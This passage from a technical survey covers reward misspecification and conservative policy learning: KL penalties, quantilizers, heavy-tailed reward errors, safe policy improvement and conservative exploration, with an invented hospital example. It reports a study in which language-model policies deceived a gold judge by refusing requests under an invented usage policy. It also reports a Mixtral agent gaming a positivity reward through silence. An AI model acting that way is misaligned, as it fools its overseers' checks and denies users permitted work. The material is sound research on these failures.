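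The stand-in for true reward can also fail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall. When they reasoned first, the trained policies earned very high gold scores by deceiving the gold judge. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declared the refusal appropriate. Designers who relied on the gold scores would have had no reason to stop training. The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, and one small model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against a much stronger baseline.

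### When reward errors have heavy tails

If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would never fall as the proxy rose. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues infer from the observed fall in true reward that some of the proxy's errors must be of another kind.

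Heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, are an extreme case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if proxy rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

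For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average score by about 10 points or more, but its divergence is only about 0.08 nats. If it instead used answers that score above a million, it would need them only once in 100,000 times for the same gain, and its divergence would be about 0.00015 nats. By contrast, if scores were normally distributed, a policy that 1% of the time gave answers 1,000 standard deviations above the average would diverge by about 5,000 nats.

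If the enormous scores are errors, such a policy is no better than the reference policy, and the penalty barely discourages it. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalized policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

A quantilizer limits the harm even with heavy tails. At q = 0.1, at most one in 100,000 of its answers would score above 1,000. But it can still lose the benefit of departing from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues show that as an agent raises the minimum score it accepts, the expected true value of its answers can fall back to the reference policy's average, because nearly all of the highest scores are errors.

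The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have increased the divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. Designers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by limiting the range of the reward, but this doesn't remove ordinary errors. In the treatment example, rewards never exceed 1, and the agent still overuses treatment 5.

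### When the reference policy is an imitator

The penalty can also fail because of the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves this for an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator. The imitator initially gives shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight toward programs that predict the recorded actions well.

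The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first admission of a new year. Once E happens, some policy can earn almost the highest possible proxy reward while staying close to the imitator. Its total divergence from the imitator, however many steps remain, depends mainly on the number of bits needed to describe E and the proxy reward.

The proof pairs each program with a longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that maximize the proxy reward. Suppose the extra instructions take 30 bits, an invented figure that is probably far too low. The longer program then starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about a billionth. The records can't reduce this share, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about a billionth to the demonstrator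 switching to reward-seeking after E. An agent that makes this switch has a total divergence of at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, even if it never switches back.

More demonstrations barely help. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, so E needs a longer description, but the length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The theorem also holds even if the demonstrators would never have done what the agent does after E.

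No real imitator considers every program, and some make the opposite mistake. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks trained to imitate movements can become more certain in situations far from the demonstrations. The main term of the penalty is then the squared difference between the agent's action and the imitator's, divided by twice the imitator's variance. If the difference is 1 and the imitator's standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.1, this term rises from 0.5 to 50. The penalty then pulls the agent toward what may be a bad guess. Using an imitator whose uncertainty increased away from the demonstrations fixed the problem and greatly improved performance. In an unfamiliar situation, the penalty can therefore be much too weak or much too strong, depending on how uncertain the imitator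 is there.

A related problem arises when the reference policy doesn't match the records. A hospital might estimate the effects of treatments from its doctors' records but use a model of national guidelines as the reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) points out that the penalty then no longer directly keeps the agent near the policy that produced the data. The agent could stay close to the guidelines and still choose treatments that the hospital's records hardly cover.

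### The silent teacher

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also describes an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's side and served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word), but the agent either ignored it once it had found a high-scoring strategy or never learned anything. They then built a network whose total divergence over the conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

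With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of its divergence came at the start, because Mixtral itself predicts more empty lines once a conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only some of the time.

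With 10 nats of divergence, an agent can make a behavior about 22,000 times as common. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The less optimized policy usually won:

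| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy against 20 nats | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference policy against 10 nats | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

With the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though longer conversations have a lower divergence per token. Once the agent had switched to empty replies, continuing them added almost no divergence. A limit per token would allow more total divergence in a longer conversation, so designers who want to prevent such switches should limit the total.

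The experiment covers one task and six successful training runs, and its judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, is an old model. It gives good evidence that an agent can make a lasting switch to simple behavior with only a small divergence penalty, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's assumption that the policies with the highest rewards are simple.

### Checkable rewards and weaker penalties

For mathematics and programming, developers now commonly get rewards from a program instead of a reward model. The program checks each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Dymetman notes that some researchers have recently dropped the divergence penalty for this kind of training because they consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

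Such training makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but researchers have found that it can also make the model less likely than before training to be right at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 10%. On average it succeeds in 35% of first attempts, and with 50 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first figure to 100% and lowers the second to zero, first-attempt success rises to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

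The reward doesn't prevent this loss of variety, because a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different ones. Dymetman shows that a very small penalty would, in theory, break the tie. As λ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, this limit is the same as a 0.2-quantilizer, with a divergence of 1.6 nats. With a perfect checker, this is a natural stopping point, because diverging further would not increase the reward.

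Real networks can rarely match this policy exactly, and the penalty may then favor a worse substitute. In Dymetman's small example with five possible answers, one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the ideal variety, while another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. When λ is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Weakening the penalty therefore reduces variety in this example, even though in theory a weaker penalty leads toward the ideal policy.

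Checkers also make mistakes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze training without a penalty. They find that if the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, its errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If it accepts a larger share of wrong answers, the model gets steadily worse. Experiments on Python programming with artificial checking errors showed the same boundary. This is reassuring about random errors, but a checker that accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones may accept one particular wrong program every time, and training would then keep rewarding an agent that finds it.

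### Pessimistic selection among samples

Some recent methods leave the language model unchanged and choose more cautiously among its answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a small Llama model to test best-of-n with a penalty for unusual answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty added, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with 512 samples.

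The best strength for the penalty varied between tasks. In a separate test on the same mathematics problems, giving the penalty 80% of the weight worked best, with 81.0% accuracy at 512 samples. With an equivalent weight on a set of harder and very different problems, the combined score fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%, while the penalty alone, with no reward model, stayed at about 22%. Designers would need correct answers for a new task to know which weight to use.

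*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead penalizes the whole distribution of selected answers using chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratios rather than their logarithms and subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example above, chi-squared divergence stays near 100 as the threshold rises, while KL divergence shrinks toward zero. With even heavier tails, chi-squared divergence would shrink too. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the method as too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones.

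### How designers choose the coefficient

The choice of λ determines which policy counts as best. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain that with any positive λ, the best policy keeps every action the reference policy might take. It adjusts their probabilities until reward minus λ times the logarithm of the probability ratio is the same for all of them. With λ = 0.1 in the treatment example, this figure is 0.61 for every treatment, and 2% of patients still receive treatment 1, which has the lowest reward. Keeping every action may preserve useful precautions, but it also preserves known mistakes. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that an algorithm can learn quickly on the penalized objective and still do poorly on reward alone.

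The coefficient also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ must also be 10 times as large to produce the same policy. A coefficient of 0.01 in one study may therefore be a stronger penalty than 0.2 in another.

Published studies mostly choose λ by trial. Coste and colleagues picked the value that gave each method the best final gold score. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewards models for their own certainty, compares coefficients of 0 and 0.005 and finds that the penalty moderately reduces collapse in a small model. Liu and colleagues used no penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. Other developers adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a target, but they still have to choose the target. None of these procedures sets λ according to how much harm people would accept.

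For rewards of 0 or 1, Dymetman proposes choosing a target success rate and calculating λ from it. The penalty solution multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/λ). Raising success from 20% to 90% therefore requires a λ of about 0.28, and raising it to 99% requires about 0.17. A success rate is easier to discuss than λ, but it measures only what the checker accepts.

Designers could also derive λ from a harm budget if the proxy reward has a maximum. Under the exact solution, no action becomes more than exp((highest reward − average reference reward)/λ) times as common as under the reference policy. Suppose a hospital will accept five times the demonstrators' hidden harm. In the treatment example, the highest reward is 1 and the average is 0.43, so λ should be at least 0.57/ln 5, or about 0.35. The quantilizer's guarantee then applies to the penalized agent if no hidden reward is positive.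 For the same protection, the penalized agent has an expected proxy reward of 0.51, compared with 0.66 for the 0.2-quantilizer. The guarantee also requires that training reach the exact solution and that the reference policy be the trusted policy itself, not an imitator.

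## Widening the limit as evidence accumulates

A harm budget or a penalty coefficient limits an agent before anyone has seen how its new behavior turns out. Designers can also start the agent at a baseline, the demonstrated behavior, and let it move further away as results come in. How far it may go depends on how many results there are for each action and how confident the designers want to be.

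### How many results are enough

Suppose each result gets a score from 0 to 1. An analyst wants 95% confidence that an action's true average is no more than 0.05 below its recorded average. If the results are independent and come from the same conditions, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With both at 0.05, n is about 600. Halving ε to 0.025 increases n to about 2,400, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% instead increases it to only about 1,400.

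Checking many actions together takes fairly little extra data. For 95% confidence about 100 actions at once, the analyst can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises n to about 1,520. This protects the agent from picking an action whose estimate is high only by chance. Repeated reviews need the same correction. If a hospital considers widening the limit at 20 separate reviews, each with a 5% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake could reach 64%. Dividing the 5% among the reviews prevents this and requires about 1,200 results each time.

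Sorting patients into groups is a bigger problem. OVISS covered more than 14,000 patients, but dividing them evenly into 100 groups would leave about 140 in each, so no treatment could reach 600 results in any group.

### Changing only well-recorded actions

Safe policy improvement means learning a new policy from fixed records, with a stated level of confidence that it does no worse than the baseline, apart from a small margin. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) do this by counting records. If an action has fewer than a threshold of N∧ records in a situation, the agent takes it exactly as often as the baseline does. The agent gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N∧ records.

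The five invented treatments show how the limit widens. Suppose N∧ is 600, all the patients are alike, and the recorded scores are accurate. As before, each use of treatment 5 does 2 units of harm that the score leaves out.

| Patients on record | Treatments with 600 records | What the agent does | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | Copies the baseline | 0.43 | 0.41 |
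| 4,000 | 1, 2 and 3 | Gives treatment 3 to 95% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 15,000 | 1 to 4 | Gives treatment 4 to 99% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 60,000 | All | Gives treatment 5 to everyone | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The rule works very well up to 15,000 patients. Then treatment 5 qualifies and the true value falls sharply, although the estimate of the treatment's score is correct. More records of a score make its estimate more accurate, but they don't reveal harm that the score omits. Designers could also apply a quantilizer's cap. With a cap of 5, no more than 5% of patients would receive treatment 5, however many records it had.

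Laroche and colleagues also derive N∧ from the shortfall that designers will accept:

N∧ = 8V² ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

V is the largest possible total reward, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and ζ the acceptable shortfall. γ is the discount factor, meaning that a reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed. One test problem is a grid with 25 squares and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and V = 1. For a shortfall of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8 million records of every action in every square. The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. At a threshold of 20, the theorem's bound on the shortfall is more than 100, which gives no protection when the total reward is at most 1.

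The case for small thresholds therefore rests on experiments, and these are encouraging. In the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often learned a disastrous policy, because even large data sets contained some actions only once or twice. Laroche and colleagues found that the count rule's average over its worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions for low thresholds and very small data sets. In randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the count rules were safe by this measure. With a poor baseline, they were too cautious until the data sets grew, and ordinary learning did better.

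A variant lets the agent take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline, but never more often. It has no proof of safety, but in the tests it was usually safer and performed better than the original rule. Part of its advantage came from the fact that the baseline tended to choose better-than-average actions, and when the data came from random behavior, the original rule did slightly better. In a hospital, the variant could drop a rare precaution, such as calling a senior colleague, because of a few bad outcomes.

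No situation repeats exactly in a simulated helicopter task, so Laroche and colleagues counted nearby records as partial matches. A neural network trained without the count rule did worse than the baseline on average. With the rule and a threshold of 8 or more, training beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs. But these partial matches depend on the units designers use to measure distance.

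Later work on the rule still relies on trial and error to set the threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 because that seemed the best compromise in the experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) removes another obstacle by proving safety bounds for cases where the baseline has to be estimated from the records, as it usually would be in a hospital.

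### Comparing policies under the same conditions

A cautious manager might accept a new policy only if its worst plausible result beats the old policy's best plausible result. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test can reject an obvious improvement. In their example, the new policy gains 1 point in a well-understood situation and otherwise behaves like the old one. Both policies then reach a poorly understood situation worth either −10 or +10. The new policy's worst result is −9 and the old policy's best is +10, so the new policy fails the test, even though it is 1 point better in either case.

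Petrik and colleagues instead choose the policy π that achieves

the maximum over π of the minimum over plausible models of (return of π − return of the baseline)

The baseline always scores zero here, so the solution can't score below zero. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline. This is the same requirement that favored no departure in the moth example: to do no worse than copying would have done under the same conditions. It permits more departure in a problem with many situations, because the agent can depart in the well-understood ones and copy in the rest.

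It can also favor a partial departure. Suppose one new action gains 1 point under the first plausible model and nothing under the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but an agent that picks between them with equal probability gains half a point on average under both models. This mixture comes directly from the uncertainty, whereas maximizing info-gap robustness led to a share of zero or 100% in several earlier examples.

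The range of plausible models depends on how many times each action has been recorded. With 25 situations, four actions and 95% confidence, an analyst who has 12 or fewer records of an action can't rule out any of its possible effects. Reducing the error to 0.1, on a scale where 2 means no information, takes about 5,000 records. Knowing the mechanism can greatly reduce the number of records needed. When Petrik and colleagues tested their method on buying and selling stored energy, they treated the physics of the battery as known, so they had to estimate only the movements among 10 price levels instead of the effects of 1,000 combinations of situation and action.

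Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the baseline's effects are known perfectly. This approximation did best in most of the energy tests. In a problem about steering customers through a website, its advantage was greatest with few samples.

### A guarantee over a range of settings

Methods like these usually depend on a setting that someone has to get right. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) try to make the setting matter less by training two networks against each other. The actor proposes a policy, and the critic is trained to estimate rewards in a way that fits the records but rates the actor as low as possible relative to the demonstrators. They call this relative pessimism. A number β sets how closely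 the critic's estimates must fit the recorded rewards. At β = 0 they don't have to fit at all, so the actor can be sure of not rating below the demonstrators only by imitating them.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting policy is no worse than the demonstrators' for any β of zero or more. With N records, the possible shortfall includes a term proportional to β/N, so designers can raise β as records accumulate. They can start with imitation and increase β until performance drops. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, for values of β from 0.01 to 10, the method beat the policy that produced the data. A version that used the actor's score without comparing it with the demonstrators' worked only in a narrow range of β.

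The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true value of every policy and that the actor can represent the demonstrators' policy. The results on standard test data suggest how much the second assumption matters:

| Data set | Policy that produced the data | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.2 | 85.6 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 14.8 | 92.5 |
| Hand manipulating a pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 |
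| Hand opening a door, human | 28.6 | 2.5 |
| Hand moving an object, human | 86.1 | 0.1 |

The method did very well with data from artificial agents but failed badly with data from people, and neither it nor any competing method beat the human demonstrators. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor couldn't reproduce people's actions because they depended on more than the current state, such as what the people had just been doing. The imitation gap causes a similar problem, because demonstrators act on information the agent can't observe. In an example from Vuorio and colleagues, a fruit-picking robot with no sense of touch can't reproduce the choices of pickers who feel whether fruit is ripe. These failures are a serious concern for a hospital, whose demonstrators are people with years of memory and access to the bedside. Cheng and colleagues also chose β for each data set by running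 policies in the simulator, whereas a hospital would have to try the policies on patients.

### Paying for exploration out of past results

Fixed records provide no evidence for widening the limit on actions that nobody takes, so at some point the agent has to try them. Demonstrations still help at that stage. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies an agent that a KL penalty keeps near a copy of the demonstrators. It proves that if the demonstrators are nearly optimal, the number of trial runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations would roughly halve the trials.

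The trials may still go badly, and Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit how much they can cost. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards. Their example is a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. They require that after every step t

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × baseline's average reward

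Each baseline step adds a fraction α of its reward to a budget that exploratory steps can draw on. If an exploratory step might earn nothing, α = 0.1 permits 100 exploratory steps in 1,000, because the other 900 steps earn exactly 90% of the usual reward. If every untried action is known to earn at least half as much as the baseline, the agent can take 200 exploratory steps. Once the agent has shown that a new action earns at least 90% of the baseline's reward, it can use that action without limit.

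The algorithm first picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, as many learning algorithms do. It then adds up pessimistic estimates of the rewards earned so far and the reward from this next action. If the total is high enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the baseline action. The pessimistic estimates hold at all steps simultaneously with a chosen probability, so frequent checking doesn't weaken the guarantee.

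The constraint slows learning by an amount roughly proportional to the number of new actions divided by α, so halving α doubles the slowdown. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a slowdown of this kind. In their simulation, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative averaged 0.6 and three averaged 0.4. With α = 0.1, the constrained algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint. Another algorithm, which had to satisfy the constraint only at the end, did better on average because it explored freely in the early rounds, breaking the constraint.

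Other researchers have extended the idea to cases closer to medicine. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline's action can differ from one case to the next, as a doctor's would. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers sequences of decisions and points out that the constraint can apply only to expected rewards. No agent can guarantee that its actual results will never fall behind the baseline's, because any early step may go badly by chance.

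The budget is easy to explain and α is a value judgment, but a cumulative total can hide a long run of bad outcomes. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients survive under usual care and α is 0.1. After 1,000 patients with 600 survivors, the constraint would allow the next 111 patients all to die, because 600 survivors out of 1,111 is still 54%, which is 90% of the usual rate. Totals make sense for a company, which can use last year's profits to cover this month's losses, but the survival of earlier patients doesn't compensate a patient who dies.

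### Expanding from settings known to be safe

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system by trial, applies its safety condition to every trial instead of to the total. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to adjust the controller of a small flying robot. The engineers supply one setting known to be safe and a minimum acceptable performance. The algorithm tests only settings that it can show, with high confidence, will stay above that minimum. Among the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the range it can show to be safe, it tests the one whose performance is most uncertain.

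The algorithm extends the safe set to untested settings using an assumed limit on how quickly performance can change. Suppose a setting of 5 performs at least 6 points above the minimum, and the engineers assume that performance changes by at most 2 points per unit. All settings from 2 to 8 are then safe. If a test at 8 shows performance at least 5 points above the minimum, the safe set extends to 10.5. But if performance can change by 4 points per unit, the algorithm would still classify a setting of 8 as safe even though its performance might be 6 points below the minimum.

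*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety requirements at once. It proves that each expansion of the safe set takes a limited number of tests, and that the set keeps growing until the assumptions allow no more. Some versions don't require engineers to state a maximum rate of change, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). They rely only on a statistical model's confidence bounds, but the model still assumes that nearby settings perform similarly.

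SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap, so it may miss safe regions that are separate from the one where it starts (*BOATS*, 2024). If moderate doses of two drugs interact badly while low and high doses are both safe, an agent that starts with low doses will never try the high ones. That limitation seems acceptable when a single bad trial could kill someone. It also means that SafeOpt will find improvements close to existing practice but miss distant strategies like those AlphaZero discovered.

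Smoothness is a natural assumption for doses and controller settings, but it is much harder to state for choices such as whether to operate or which sentence to write next.

### Asking when plausible demonstrators disagree

When an agent can't tell whether an action is safe, it can ask someone. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that decides when to ask by comparing many models of the demonstrator. Their setting has no restarts, even during training, so one mistake can change everything that follows.

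The imitator weights each model by how probable it is given the records, then ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with a probability equal to the remainder.

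| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patient: continue | 90% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Familiar patient: call a colleague | 9% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Familiar patient: large dose | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar patient: ask for help | | | | 10% |
| Strange patient: continue | 90% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Strange patient: call a colleague | 10% | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Strange patient: large dose | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
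| Strange patient: ask for help | | | | 80% |

If one of the remaining models is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the real demonstrator would, so an action the demonstrator would never take gets zero probability, even if the other models allow it. The correct model stays in the set throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the cutoff fraction is smaller than δ times that model's starting weight. With a starting weight of one in a million and a δ of 5%, the cutoff must be below one in 20 million. A lower cutoff keeps more models, so a designer who wants more confidence has to accept more requests for help.

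*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes this imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty. As long as the correct model stays in the set, limiting the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator also limits its divergence from the trusted policy. A limit relative to an ordinary imitator does not guarantee this.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite. If that sum were 10, the agent could have a 10% or higher chance of asking on at most 10,000 steps, and a 1% or higher chance on at most 10 million. This bound means that requests become rarer, but not that they stop. If the probability of asking fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, the bound would be satisfied, but the agent might still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

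Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a realistic scale, because it must compare an enormous range of possible models. A rough substitute would be to train several neural networks and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. The proposal's advocates are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same records can easily share a mistake, in which case they agree and the agent doesn't ask for help. Even when the agent does ask, the answer has to arrive in time, which is difficult in septic shock.

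### Calibrating departure with trials

Recent work on calibration uses observed failures to set the limit. The closest example is the conformal method of Prinster and colleagues (2026), which raises a cap on departure from a safe policy while the estimated risk stays within a tolerance. In the basic conformal calculation, an analyst adds one imaginary failure to the records. If the n real records contain no failures, the estimated failure rate is then 1/(n + 1), so 19 records are enough for a tolerance of 5%. If the new policy may make an action five times as common, the imaginary failure can count five times as much, and the analyst needs about 95 records.

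If many hospitals each calibrated an agent this way, the average failure rate would be at most 5%, though some hospitals would have a higher rate. To be 95% confident that its own agent's failure rate is below 5%, a hospital needs 59 trials with no failures.

Ruling out rare disasters takes far more trials, as it did in an audit of past cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The trials must also involve the new behavior. If the agent departs from usual care for only 1% of patients, collecting 30,000 departures takes 3 million patients.

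A trial can also cause the harm it is supposed to rule out. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the hospital will probably discover this when a patient dies, after about 1,000 cases on average. That may be a reasonable way to learn about a reversible harm, but it makes no sense for a harm so large that it must not happen once, such as the release of a dangerous organism. Delayed results make the problem worse. Laroche and colleagues mention treatments whose results take years to appear, during which a bad policy may do irreversible damage. A hospital that treats 100 patients a month and waits a year for results will have treated 1,200 patients before it has any results from the first month.

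A rule that improves the average outcome can still cause irreversible harm, even without a disaster. Suppose a new rule saves 2 more lives per 100 among nine-tenths of patients and causes 10 more deaths per 100 among the rest. It saves 0.8 lives per 100 overall, so it passes any test of average improvement. Designers could require that results be no worse in each group, but they would have fewer records for each group. For actions that nobody can undo, they would do better to forbid exploration or require a person's approval, and to use methods that depend on averages only for other actions.

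### When conditions change

All of these counts assume that old results are informative about new cases. Suppose a treatment had an average score of 0.70 over 600 patients, and a new strain of bacteria reduces its true average to 0.50. After 60 more patients, the recorded average is still about 0.68. After 600 more, it is 0.60, which is off by 0.10, twice the analyst's stated error.

Using only the latest 600 results would solve this for a common treatment. For a treatment that 1% of patients receive, replacing the old results would take 60,000 patients, and the agent would have to return to copying long before then. Narrowing the limit can take less evidence than widening it. An average of 0.60 or less over 150 recent patients is enough for 95% confidence that the true average has fallen below 0.70. A hospital could therefore return the agent to the baseline after fewer results than it requires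 before letting the agent depart again.

Returning to the baseline helps only if the baseline still works. A policy can stay no worse than usual care while both get much worse, for example if usual care depends on an antibiotic that no longer kills the bacteria. Wu and colleagues also study rewards that may change in any way, but they assume that the baseline's reward stays fixed. Even so, the reward lost to their constraint grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α, so at α = 0.1 that factor is 100 instead of 10.

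Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's system has a controller that compensates for changed conditions, but they also prepare for change during training. Their learner has to match the expert at the demonstrated states and across every distribution of states within a chosen distance of them. The expert never demonstrated what to do at those nearby states, so the method estimates the expert's actions from how they changed along the recorded path. They tested the design on a simulated drone that had to avoid unsafe areas. The distance has to be large enough to cover both the disturbances and the errors in estimating the expert, and engineers have to set it before they know what will change.
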